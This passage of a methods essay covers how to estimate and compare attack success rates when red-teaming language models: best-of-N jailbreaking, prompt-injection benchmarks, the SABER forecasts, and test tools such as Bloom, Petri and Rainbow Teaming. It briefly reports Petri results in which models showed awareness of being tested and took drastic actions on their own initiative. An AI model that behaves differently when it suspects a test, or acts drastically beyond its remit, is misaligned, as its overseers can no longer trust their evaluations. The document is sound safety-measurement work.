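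In this design the batch failure rate is ASR@*N*, the share of requests for which at least one of *N* attempts yields a harmful output. All *N* attempts at a request are harmless with probability (1 − *θ*)^*N*, and averaging over requests gives

ASR@*N* = 1 − average of (1 − *θ*)^*N*

The root formula assumes instead that the share of clean batches is (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the average of *θ*. With more than one attempt, the two shares are equal only if every request has the same *θ*.

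Suppose 10% of requests have a *θ* of 0.2 and the model never fails on the rest, so *p* is 2%. With ten attempts per request, a vulnerable request yields at least one harmful response 89% of the time, and 8.9% of all batches fail. Taking the tenth root gives an estimate of 0.93%, less than half the true rate. Testing more requests would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

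If the tester instead picks a new request at random for each of the ten candidates, each candidate is harmful with probability 2%, independently of the others. Then 18.3% of batches fail, and the inversion correctly returns 2%. A tester who still has every response to repeated requests can approximate this design by shuffling the responses before forming batches, so that each batch mixes ten different requests.

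With repeated attempts, the inversion always errs by making the model look safer than it is, because requests with unequal failure rates leave more batches clean than requests with equal rates and the same average would. The inverted figure is therefore a lower limit on *p*. The upper limit is the batch failure rate itself, which *p* reaches if the model always fails on some requests and never on the others. A tester who saw only the 8.9% could conclude that *p* lies between 0.93% and 8.9%, apart from sampling error.

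Clean tests are also much weaker evidence when attempts repeat the same request. If each of 200 clean batches is ten attempts at one request, the upper bound on *p* rises from 0.15% back to 1.5%, because the model could always fail on a small group of requests that the 200 missed, and repeating those 200 would not find it.

### A check that uses several batch sizes

If the requests are unequal, the inverted estimate falls as the batches grow. The table shows this for the example above.

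| Attempts per request | Batches that fail | Inverted estimate of *p* (true value 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 0.93% |
| 50 | 10.0% | 0.21% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 0.11% |

After 50 attempts, nearly every vulnerable request has failed at least once. Further attempts add almost no failing batches, but the formula spreads the same failures over more candidates, so its estimate falls. With a fresh request for every candidate, the last column would show 2% in every row.

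Published figures show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a prompt injection benchmark, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, these figures would imply per-attempt success rates of 4.7%, 4.0% and 1.0%. If every test had an independent 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the success rate with 100 attempts would have been above 99%.

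A falling estimate can also come from near-copies within a batch, or from a judge that ranks large batches less accurately than small ones, so it doesn't prove that unequal requests are the cause. A flat estimate over a narrow range doesn't prove much either, because in the example, going from one attempt to two lowers the estimate by only 0.2 points, too little for a normal-sized test to detect. The check also needs data at more than one batch size. If the log records which attempt failed first, the tester can compute the failure rate at every smaller size from the same run.

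### Estimating from all the attempts

A tester who kept a label for every attempt can estimate ASR@*N* more precisely than by checking only whether each batch contained a harmful output. The standard method comes from programming tests in which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave a model 164 problems and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts passed its tests. The share of problems solved, pass@*k*, is the same measure as ASR@*N* with passing attempts in place of harmful ones.

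Making exactly *k* attempts and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts at each problem and estimated pass@*k* for values of *k* up to 100. If *c* of *m* attempts succeed, their estimate for one problem is

1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

The fraction is the share of all groups of *k* attempts, chosen from the *m*, that contain no success. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 groups of five contain none, so the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The estimate is unbiased because each group of *k* attempts fails completely with probability (1 − *θ*)^*k*, so the expected share of groups with no success is also (1 − *θ*)^*k*.

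The obvious shortcut is to estimate the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as 1 − (1 − *θ̂*)^*k*, where *θ̂* = *c*/*m* is the observed success share. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), which uses the unbiased formula for both attacks and problem-solving, confirms the bias in simulations. The bias can be large. For a request with a *θ* of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%, but a tester who made 100 attempts and used the shortcut would get 47% on average.

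The unbiased formula works only for *k* up to the number of attempts made. With 100 attempts, it gives no estimate for *k* = 1,000, because a set of 100 contains no groups of 1,000. If a request produced no harm in 100 attempts, the formula gives zero for every *k* up to 100, but the request might still produce harm in 1,000 attempts.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to the old Llama 2 7B model without any attack. None succeeded with one attempt each. With 100 attempts at each unchanged request, a language-model judge found at least one harmful response for 50% of the requests, and a rough manual reading gave 42%. (A check that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases gave 100%.) Nguyen and colleagues note that the rate at 100 attempts does not estimate the rate per attempt. If the judge's 50% is correct, the average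 per-attempt rate *θ* could be as low as 0.7%. The single-attempt run, which had no successes, rules out only averages above about 6%.

### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

Forecasting ASR@1000 from 100 attempts requires an assumption about the requests that have not failed yet. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SABER, which assumes that *θ* follows a Beta distribution across requests. The Beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, *α* and *β*. Its density is proportional to *θ*^(*α* − 1) · (1 − *θ*)^(*β* − 1), and its mean is *α*/(*α* + *β*). When *α* is below 1, many requests have a *θ* close to zero.

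The tester makes *m* attempts at each request and counts the harmful responses, *c*. Averaging the binomial probability of *c* over all the values *θ* might take gives the beta-binomial likelihood. For one request, leaving out a factor that doesn't involve *α* or *β*, it is

B(*c* + *α*, *m* − *c* + *β*) / B(*α*, *β*)

where B is the Beta function, the constant that makes the density's total probability 1. A computer finds the *α* and *β* that make the product over all requests largest. One could instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the observed shares *c*/*m*, but that would treat a request with no failures in ten attempts as one that can never fail. The beta-binomial likelihood allows for the chance that ten attempts missed a small *θ*.

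Setting *c* to zero gives the probability that a random request survives. After *N* attempts it is B(*α*, *β* + *N*)/B(*α*, *β*), and for large *N* this simplifies to the scaling law

ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*)/Γ(*β*)] · *N*^(−*α*)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of surviving requests by 10^(−*α*). For any single request, the chance of survival shrinks much faster, by a constant factor at every attempt. The average shrinks slowly because the requests that survive many attempts are mostly those with a tiny *θ*.

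Feng and colleagues simulate a case with *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4, where the average *θ* is 9.1%. The table shows what this case implies for repeated attempts at the same request and for attempts that each use a new request.

| Attempts | At least one failure, same request | At least one failure, fresh requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |

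The version of SABER that did best in most tests anchors the forecast to the failure rate already measured at *m* attempts:

ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*m*) · (*m*/*N*)^*α*

If 74% of requests have produced a harmful output within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, the share that haven't should shrink from 26% to about 10% after 1,000 attempts. Anchoring the estimate to the result at 100 attempts removes *β* from the formula and corrects some of the error if the true distribution isn't quite a Beta.

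Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. Suppose 80% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts. Reaching 95% would take about 570 attempts if *α* is 0.8 and 3,200 if it is 0.4. Feng and colleagues say that a small *α* means rapid growth and a modest number of attempts, but their formula implies that a small *α* means slow growth and many attempts.

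SABER needs the count *c* for each request, which a log of nominated maxima doesn't contain. If the log has only one harmful-or-harmless label per request and every batch is the same size, it gives only the batch failure rate, which infinitely many pairs of *α* and *β* fit equally well. If batch sizes vary independently of the requests, the tester can still fit the model. Each clean batch of size *k* contributes B(*α*, *β* + *k*)/B(*α*, *β*) to the likelihood, and each failing batch contributes 1 minus that amount.

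### How accurate the forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from a public benchmark, using three attack programs, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true ASR@1000. They then forecast ASR@1000 from only 100 of those attempts, drawn at random, and repeated this five times. They compared SABER with the shortcut described above, which puts each request's observed share into 1 − (1 − *θ̂*)^*N*.

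SABER's forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the shortcut's missed by 12.04. The shortcut is less accurate because it assumes that a request with no failures so far will never fail. A request with a *θ* of 0.2% has an 82% chance of no failures in 100 attempts, but an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

The table shows the six combinations scored by the stricter judge.

| Attack program and model | Fitted *α* | True ASR@1000 | Shortcut | SABER |
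|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.15 | 72.2% | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| A, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.01 | 99.3% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| B, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.31 | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| B, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| C, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.72 | 98.4% | 90.3% | 97.9% |
| C, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 92.7% | 73.3% | 90.6% |

Both models are old, so the attack success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment is good evidence about the estimator, because it compared the forecasts with measured rates. These "true" rates depend on the judge, however. For attack program B on Llama-3.1-8B, ASR@1000 was 97.6% under the other judge instead of 88.0%, a larger difference than any of SABER's errors.

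SABER tends to make models look safer than they are. Its forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two, a tendency that Feng and colleagues acknowledge but cannot explain. Their confidence interval for the anchored forecast also accounts only for uncertainty in *α* and treats the measured rate at *m* attempts as exact, so it is too narrow for generalizing beyond the 159 requests.

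Spreading the attempts over many requests makes the estimates more accurate. With about 800 attempts in total, ten at each of 80 requests gave an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for 20 attempts at each of 40. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, the estimate of *α* was most precise with around ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same forecasting problem with similar budgets, using up to about 100 attempts per prompt to predict success within as many as 1,000. It also checks its predictions against 10,000 withheld attempts per problem.

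The Beta assumption is the weak point, although it passed statistical tests of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. It fit poorly where too many requests failed almost always or almost never. More fundamentally, under a Beta distribution every request fails eventually, so ASR@*N* must approach 100% as *N* grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share *π* of requests never fails and ASR@*N* levels off at 1 − *π*. In the example at the start of this section, 90% of requests never fail, and the true ASR@1000 is 10%, the same as ASR@100. The basic anchored formula would give a forecast above 10% for any positive *α*.

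The Opus 4.5 figures show how much can depend on this choice. Both models below assume that repeated attempts at one test are independent. In the first, 63% of the tests have a *θ* of 7.5% and the rest never fail. This gives success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, almost exactly as reported. The second uses a Beta distribution that matches the reported rates at 1 and 100 attempts. It gives 28% at 10 attempts, which is a worse fit but not an absurd one. At 1,000 attempts, the first model predicts 63% and the second 84%. Finding out which is right will require more attempts at the tests that have not yet failed.

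### When two success rates can be compared

Whether two published success rates can be compared also depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for using such a comparison to claim that one model is safer, or one attack stronger, than another. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, requires each reported rate to measure its quantity accurately. They illustrate the first with a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

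Huang and colleagues' comparison of 89% with 31% on Llama 2 fails the first condition because the two rates are based on different numbers of attempts. They also concluded that certain text-generation settings make a model more vulnerable. To separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all of them. The success rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature, a setting that makes the model's word choices more random as it increases.

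Variation in *θ* between requests explains this. At higher temperatures *θ* fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others, so the average hardly changed. With 49 attempts, though, a request with a *θ* of 2% fails at least once 63% of the time, while a request with a *θ* of zero never fails. Two settings with the same *p* can therefore have very different batch failure rates.

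A large comparison of 17 attack methods counted the best of about 50 attempts for each method, but only one attempt for the unmodified requests. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts too, at a high temperature, and reached a success rate of 83% on Llama 2 7B. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the attacks' apparent power came from repeated attempts. Any attack that gets several attempts should therefore be compared with repeated attempts at the unmodified request.

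A comparison can meet the first condition and still fail the second. Some of the requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten "political activities" requests in that comparison would clearly break the policy it was meant to test. The judge may also make different mistakes on different models. They construct a case in which two models each fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's errors are mostly misses on one model and mostly false alarms on the other.

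These conditions are sound, but matching the number of attempts does not guarantee a ranking that holds for other numbers. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, attack program A succeeded more often than B on the first attempt, but B had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Both rankings are correct, and which one applies depends on how many times an attacker is willing to try.

Giving two attacks the same number of attempts doesn't equalize their effort. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on one model. When the first was allowed one response and the second up to 25, the first was 32 points behind. When each was allowed up to five, the first was 50 points ahead. But in the revised test the second attack also had fewer starting points, and it used extra model calls that didn't count toward the limit, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of responses alone. Nguyen and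 colleagues advise reporting the success rate over a range of budgets, together with the stopping rule and any auxiliary model calls. The success rates across budgets also provide the data for the batch-size check.

### Multi-attempt figures in system cards

Some developers now publish part of that curve. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down prompt-injection results by number of attempts, type of environment and whether extra safeguards were on. When the model operated a graphical interface without the safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

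If every attack on the graphical interface had independently had a 17.8% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts instead of 200. The targets must therefore have differed greatly in how easy they were to attack, or the attempts must have been strongly dependent in some other way. Calculating the per-attempt rate from the 200-attempt figure under the same assumptions would give 0.8%, less than a twentieth of the measured rate.

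The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the later Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a general prompt-injection test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. That is a real improvement against an attacker with 15 tries, but the rate per attempt could be anywhere from 0.13% to 2.0% for Opus 5 and from 0.38% to 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Also publishing the single-attempt rate would remove this uncertainty and indicate whether the remaining failures come from a few tests that nearly always break the model or from many that occasionally do.

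## When automated red-teaming can use the correction

The root formula applies unchanged to automated red-teaming in one simple case. A generator with fixed instructions and settings produces candidates independently. The software groups them into batches, a judge scores every candidate, and the log records *k*, the top-scoring candidate, and its label. The corrected rate then applies to every candidate the generator produced, including those the software deleted.

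Jones and colleagues generated queries in this way, sampling 100,000 of them independently from a model given a single fixed instruction, so no query depended on an earlier one's result. They measured each query's elicitation probability instead of keeping maxima. But a tester could get one response to each query, form 10,000 batches of ten, keep the worst of each, and recover the candidate failure rate by taking the tenth root.

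In the running example, the corrected rate of 2.1% applies to all 2,000 candidates together and to the next one the generator produces. Among the 1,800 discarded candidates, the rate is about 0.2%, because the tester kept most of the harmful ones.

Published results often lack the details needed for this calculation. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* draws on a database of more than 400 papers. The company, which sells red-teaming software, regularly finds that it can't reproduce a reported rate without reconstructing details that most papers don't disclose. The factors it lists include the number of attempts.

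### The generator's rate and the users' rate

A correct estimate of *p* still describes only the generator's candidates. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate has a definite meaning only once the tester has specified what counts as success, which distribution of harmful requests is of interest, and what constraints the attacker works under. A tester who picks a generator without considering the distribution of requests has still chosen one, and it may be nothing like the requests users send.

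Changing the generator can change the result even when the model under test stays the same. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic tool that writes test scenarios for a chosen behavior and runs them as conversations. In one experiment, they kept the scenarios and the judge fixed and changed only the model that conducted the conversations. They tested for a planted quirk, a tendency to become more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. When GPT-5 conducted the conversations, the average scores of the models with and without the quirk differed by about one point on a ten-point scale, compared with about six points for the other conducting models.

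If the tester knows what share of users' requests falls under each topic, reweighting can remove part of the mismatch. Suppose half of the generator's candidates concern a topic where 4% are harmful and half concern a topic where 0.2% are. The generator's rate is 2.1%. If only 1% of users' requests concern the riskier topic, the users' rate would be 0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.2%, or about 0.24%. To get the two topic rates from nominated maxima, the tester has to keep each batch within one topic and do the inversion separately for each topic, because most of the cases kept from mixed batches would come from the riskier topic.

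Reweighting also assumes that users' requests on a topic resemble the generator's, which is doubtful when the generator is meant to provoke failures. Jones and colleagues point out that optimizing for a behavior can turn up cases too rare to occur in use and can miss real failures by searching in the wrong place. They assume in their own forecasts that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test. Such test sets would still not cover attackers who adjust their requests to the model's answers.

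### Near-copies in a batch

Language models asked for many test cases tend to repeat themselves, and some tools produce variants on purpose. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a suite of 50 tests consists of ten distinct scenarios and four altered versions of each.

Suppose a tester cuts such a suite into batches of ten in generation order, so that each batch holds two families of five. If the members of a family always succeed or fail together, each batch contains only two independent draws, and its effective size is two. With a candidate failure rate of 2%, about 4% of batches fail. The tenth-root correction then gives 0.4%, while a square-root correction would give the correct 2%.

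Real variants are rarely exact copies. Gupta and colleagues found that scores barely differed between variants of a scenario that nearly always or nearly never produced the behavior, but differed a good deal for scenarios in between. Suppose 4% of families are vulnerable and each variant in a vulnerable family fails half the time. The candidate failure rate is again 2%, but now 7.6% of batches fail and the tenth root gives 0.8%. The effective batch size, about 3.9 here, depends on how failures cluster within families, so a tester can't reuse one model's value for another.

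Spreading each family across different batches is better. If every batch of ten takes one member from each of ten independent families, the tenth root is correct again. The margin of error must still account for the suite having ten scenarios, not 50.

Deliberately varying the candidates within each batch causes the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose each batch contains one candidate of a type that fails 20% of the time and nine candidates of types that never fail. The true failure rate per candidate is 2%, but 20% of batches fail, so the tenth-root formula gives 2.2%. The error is small here, but it grows with the failure rate of the risky type. If that type always failed, every batch would fail and the formula would give 100% when the true rate was 10%. Assigning candidates to batches at random largely prevents this.

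### Stopping at the first success

An attack program can save money by generating candidates one at a time and stopping at the first harmful one or after *K* attempts. The number of candidates in a batch then depends on the results, because a batch has fewer than *K* candidates only if one of them was harmful.

Such a run contains more information than a nominated maximum. If the program stopped at attempt *a*, the first *a* − 1 candidates were harmless and the last was harmful, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(*a* − 1) · *p*. A run that reaches the limit without success has probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. Multiplying over all runs, with *x* successes in *A* attempts altogether, gives

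*p*^*x* · (1 − *p*)^(*A* − *x*)

This is the ordinary likelihood for a proportion. It is largest at *x*/*A*, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts actually made, so the estimate doesn't require taking a root.

Suppose 20% of candidates are harmful and the program makes 200 runs with a limit of ten attempts per run. It should find about 179 harmful candidates in 893 attempts, and dividing the first number by the second gives the correct 20%. If the tester treats the recorded run lengths as batch sizes fixed in advance, the formula for unequal batches gives about 33%, and taking a single root based on the average length gives 39%. When only 2% of candidates are harmful, most runs reach the limit, and the unequal-batch formula gives 2.1%.

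A tester whose log records only whether each run succeeded can still take the *K*th root, where *K* is the maximum number of attempts allowed per run rather than the number actually made. This works because stopping early doesn't change whether a run finds something harmful within *K* attempts.

Both methods require a fresh candidate at each attempt. If each run repeats a single request, runs on vulnerable requests stop early and contribute few attempts, so *x*/*A* is too low. In the earlier example, where 10% of requests fail 20% of the time and the rest never do, *x*/*A* is 0.94%, while the true rate is 2%.

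### Filters before the score

Many pipelines discard off-topic, repetitive or implausible candidates before the judge scores them. The corrected rate then describes only the candidates that passed the filter.

Suppose the generator writes ten candidates at a time, the filter removes four, and the judge scores the other six. If 3% of the survivors are harmful, 16.7% of batches fail, and taking the sixth root of the share that pass recovers the 3%. A tester who enters the original ten gets 1.8%. Counting every removed candidate as harmless gives nearly the same result, since 60% of 3% is 1.8%, so this figure is a lower limit on the rate before filtering. The upper limit, if every removed candidate was harmful, is 41.8%, so the kept cases barely constrain the unfiltered rate. If 0.5% of the removed candidates were harmful, the unfiltered rate would be 2%.

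Filtering can raise or lower the measured rate, depending on the filter. Gupta and colleagues took 150 conversations that tested whether a model favors itself when acting as a judge. Removing those that were unrealistic or invalid, or in which the model seemed aware of the test, slightly raised the measured rate. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a new filter for Petri, a tool in which an "auditor" model holds long conversations with the model under test. The filter has the auditor rewrite implausible messages before sending them. Together with more realistic scenarios, it roughly halved the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. The rate of one kind of misbehavior also fell, as several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities for misbehavior had become less obvious.

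A filter that makes tests more realistic may well be worth adding. But it changes the population of tests, so rates from before and after it is added are not comparable.

### When each round builds on the last

Adaptive programs cause the most serious difficulty. They build new candidates from the most harmful results found so far, which changes the generator as the test proceeds.

Suppose a program runs three rounds with equal numbers of batches of ten, and its candidates become more harmful each time.

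| Round | Candidate failure rate | Batches that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 12% | 72.1% |
| All rounds | 5.7% | 38.4% |

A tester who pools the log sees 38.4% of batches fail, and the tenth-root correction gives an estimated harmful-output rate of 4.7%. This is almost five times the starting generator's rate of 1%, but below 5.7%, the average rate of the candidates actually produced. The estimate is below that average because, as with unequal requests, harmful candidates cluster in some of the batches. It falls as the batches grow, from 5.6% with batches of two to 2.0% with batches of 100.

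Applying the correction to each round separately gives 1%, 4% and 12%. Only the first figure estimates the starting rate, and with 200 batches its standard error would be about 0.23 percentage points. The 4% describes the generator after one particular first round. If the program ran again and found different early successes, the second-round estimate might be 2% or 8%. To learn how the search usually performs, a tester has to repeat the whole search several times and treat each complete run as a single observation.

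Even inverting each round separately works only if the candidates within a round are independent. They can be independent if the program keeps its list of earlier successes fixed during the round and picks a starting point from it at random for each candidate. If all ten candidates in a batch start from the same earlier success, they will be near-copies of each other, and the estimate for that round will be too low.

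Adaptation within a single test case does not invalidate the correction. If an auditor adjusts its questions during a conversation but starts the next one with no memory of it, each conversation is still an independent draw from a fixed generator. The candidate is then the whole conversation, and *p* is a rate per conversation.

### How existing systems select cases

Bloom keeps every conversation. A judge scores each one from 1 to 10, and the reported rate is the share that score at least 7. This is already the failure rate per candidate for the chosen configuration, so taking a root would make it far too low.

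A tester could still use Bloom to reduce human review by having people read only the top-scoring conversation from each batch of ten. Bloom meets most of the conditions for this. Its configuration stays fixed, and it runs the scenarios in parallel without using the results of one to steer another. Each conversation ends once it has drawn out the behavior, but that affects only a rate per turn. Independence is less certain. Low diversity settings produce near-copies, while a model that writes scenarios to be distinct from one another may make them more varied than independent draws. Random assignment to batches would reduce both problems. Gupta and colleagues advise always citing Bloom's results with the configuration that produced them, and the corrected rate would have to be cited the same way.

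Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is meant for exploration. Its judges score every transcript and flag the most concerning ones for human review. The share of harmful cases among the flagged transcripts doesn't estimate any particular rate, but the full set of scores is available. For the comparison of models published with Petri 2.0, each model went through 181 written scenarios with two different auditors. The published figures average over all of each model's 362 transcripts, so they need no correction for selection.

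The averages still don't measure how often a model misbehaves in use. People wrote the scenarios to provoke particular behaviors and were advised to drop drafts that seemed redundant or unlikely to be informative. Anthropic cautions that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could plausibly elicit a given behavior, a number it calls "largely arbitrary", and recommends comparing models instead. This limits what readers can conclude from many safety reports, because Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

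Petri also selects among attempts within a transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, the auditor can rewind a conversation and try something else, and does so when the model under test resists. A harmful transcript may therefore be the result of several attempts. The root formula can't correct for this, because each attempt depends on the one before and the number of attempts depends on the results. Rewinding is on by default, so testers who want a rate per uninterrupted conversation need to switch it off.

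Older attack programs kept far less. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that maintains an archive of 100 prompts, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten styles. The program rewrites an archived prompt to fit another combination. A judge then compares the model's response to the new prompt with its response to the prompt already stored for that combination, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful response. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archived prompts drew harmful responses from two Llama models that are now old.

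Each archived prompt was kept after a series of comparisons with other candidates, so the 92% resembles a batch failure rate. A candidate failure rate of 12% would produce it if each cell had seen 20 independent candidates, as would a rate of 1.3% with 200 candidates per cell. Neither figure is a valid estimate, because Rainbow Teaming breaks several conditions. New candidates descend from earlier winners, the program skips rewrites that are too similar to their parents, and it directs more attempts to cells where the current prompt is weak. The number of attempts at a cell therefore depends on earlier results, as it does when a search stops at the first success.

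Samvelyan and colleagues also ran a version that ignored the archive when generating candidates, which made its generator closer to fixed. It found fewer successful attacks than the full program, as one would expect if generating candidates from earlier winners raises the failure rate during the search. A tester who logged every candidate from such a version, before comparing any with an archived prompt, could estimate the starting failure rate directly.

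*Ferret* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025) modifies Rainbow Teaming to generate several candidates in each round. It filters them for similarity and topic, scores the rest, and compares the best one with the archived prompt. Keeping only the best of the scored candidates is maxima nomination in its standard form. But the archive can change after every round, so each state of the generator may supply only one batch, which is too little to estimate a rate. Freezing the archive for 100 rounds at a time would fix this but make the search somewhat slower.

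Ferret's published success rates of 95% and 94% on two Llama models involve further selection, because they are shares of an archive that holds the best prompt found for each cell, taken at the point in the run where the share was highest. When the same safety classifier picked the winning attacks and graded them, the success rate on the older Llama model was 100%, but GPT-4 judged only 78% of those attacks successful. Such a gap is expected when a judge picks some attacks because it wrongly scored them as successful.

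Later projects have added steps to Ferret's design. *RedTWIZ* (2025) picks the best candidate and then admits it to the archive only if it differs enough from the prompts already there. A batch's maximum can therefore be harmful and still not enter the archive. If harmful prompts tend to resemble one another, the check will remove them more often than harmless ones, and an estimate based on the archive's new entries will be too low. The tester should log each batch's result before the check.

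*ARES* (2026) used a reimplementation of Ferret as a baseline and took the 3,000 highest-scoring prompts from the final archive. The root correction does not apply here because the prompts were chosen from one large pool, not one per batch. If the tester knows how many candidates the program generated, dividing the number of harmful prompts found by that total gives a lower limit on the share of harmful candidates over the whole run. For example, if the program generated 100,000 candidates and all 3,000 selected prompts were harmful, at least 3% of the candidates were harmful, but the rate at the start of the run could have been far lower.

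The table gives the direction of the error when a tester applies the root formula despite each breach.

| Condition | Breach | Direction of error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator resembles users | An attack program writes the candidates | Usually too high for ordinary users | Report the generator with the rate; reweight by topic if user shares are known |
| Candidates in a batch are independent | Near-copies share a batch | Too low | Spread each family over different batches |
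| Candidates in a batch are independent | Each batch is varied on purpose | Too high, often slightly | Assign candidates to batches at random |
| Each candidate uses a new request | All attempts repeat one request | Too low | Draw a new request for each candidate |
| Batch size doesn't depend on results | The program stops at the first success | Too high if actual lengths serve as batch sizes | Divide successes by attempts, or use the limit as *k* |
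| The judge scores every candidate | A filter removes some first | Either way; usually too low if *k* includes removed candidates | Log counts before and after the filter |
| One generator throughout | Later rounds build on earlier winners | Above the starting rate but below the average, if rates rise | Invert each round separately; use round one for the starting rate |
| Every batch leaves a result | A diversity check drops some winners | Too low if harmful winners are more alike | Log the result before the check |
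| The log keeps one case per batch | The log keeps every case | Too low | Use the plain share of harmful cases |
| Ranking and labels are correct | The judge makes mistakes | Either way | Check a random sample of discarded cases and measure the judge's error rates |

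## Sampling the discarded cases directly

Most of these errors go unnoticed because nobody looks at the discarded candidates. A tester who still has them can label some, and then no longer has to assume that the judge ranked each batch correctly or that the candidates in a batch were independent draws.

If every candidate already has a trusted label, the tester should count the harmful ones and divide by the total. The root formula is worth using only when trusted labels are expensive or the discarded records are lost. When labels are expensive, the tester can also label every kept case and a few of the discarded ones.

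### One extra label per batch

Suppose the tester labels the nominated maximum of each batch and also *r* of the other *k* − 1 candidates, chosen at random. If *h* of those others are harmful, the *r* labels will include *hr*/(*k* − 1) harmful ones on average. Multiplying the number found by (*k* − 1)/*r* therefore gives *h* on average. Adding the harmful maxima and dividing by the number of candidates gives the two-part estimator:

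*p̂* = [harmful maxima + ((*k* − 1)/*r*) · harmful others found] / (*nk*)

This argument holds whichever candidate the judge kept. If the judge wrongly passed over a harmful candidate, that candidate is among the discarded ones, and the second term accounts for it. The argument still requires the labels to be correct.

In the running example, 38 of the 200 kept cases were harmful. With one extra label per batch, each harmful candidate among the extras counts as nine, so the estimate changes in steps of 0.45 percentage points. It is 38/2,000, or 1.9%, if the tester finds no harmful extras, and rises to (38 + 9)/2,000, or 2.35%, if the tester finds one.

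Suppose four of the 1,800 discarded candidates are harmful, each in a different batch, so that the true share is 2.1%. The tester then finds none 62% of the time, one 31% of the time, and two or more 6% of the time. The estimates average 2.1%, but no single test can give that estimate.

The usual standard error is also unstable. The tester calculates it from how much the batches' contributions to the numerator vary. The result is 0.28 percentage points if no extra case is harmful and 0.56 if one is (in a batch that had already failed), while the correct value is about 0.42. The estimate therefore looks most precise when the test has missed all the harmful cases among those discarded.

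A tester who finds no harmful cases should also report an upper limit on the harmful share. If 25 harmful candidates were hidden in 25 different batches, the chance of missing them all would be (8/9)²⁵, or about 5%. Finding none is compatible with a harmful share of up to 63/2,000, or 3.15%. The root formula implied only about four hidden cases, but that estimate assumed perfect ranking.

### What the extra labels buy

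Sampling the discarded cases helps mainly when the ranking is imperfect or the draws are not independent. When both assumptions hold, it helps very little. Its standard error is then 0.42 points, compared with 0.34 for the root formula, which uses half as many labels.

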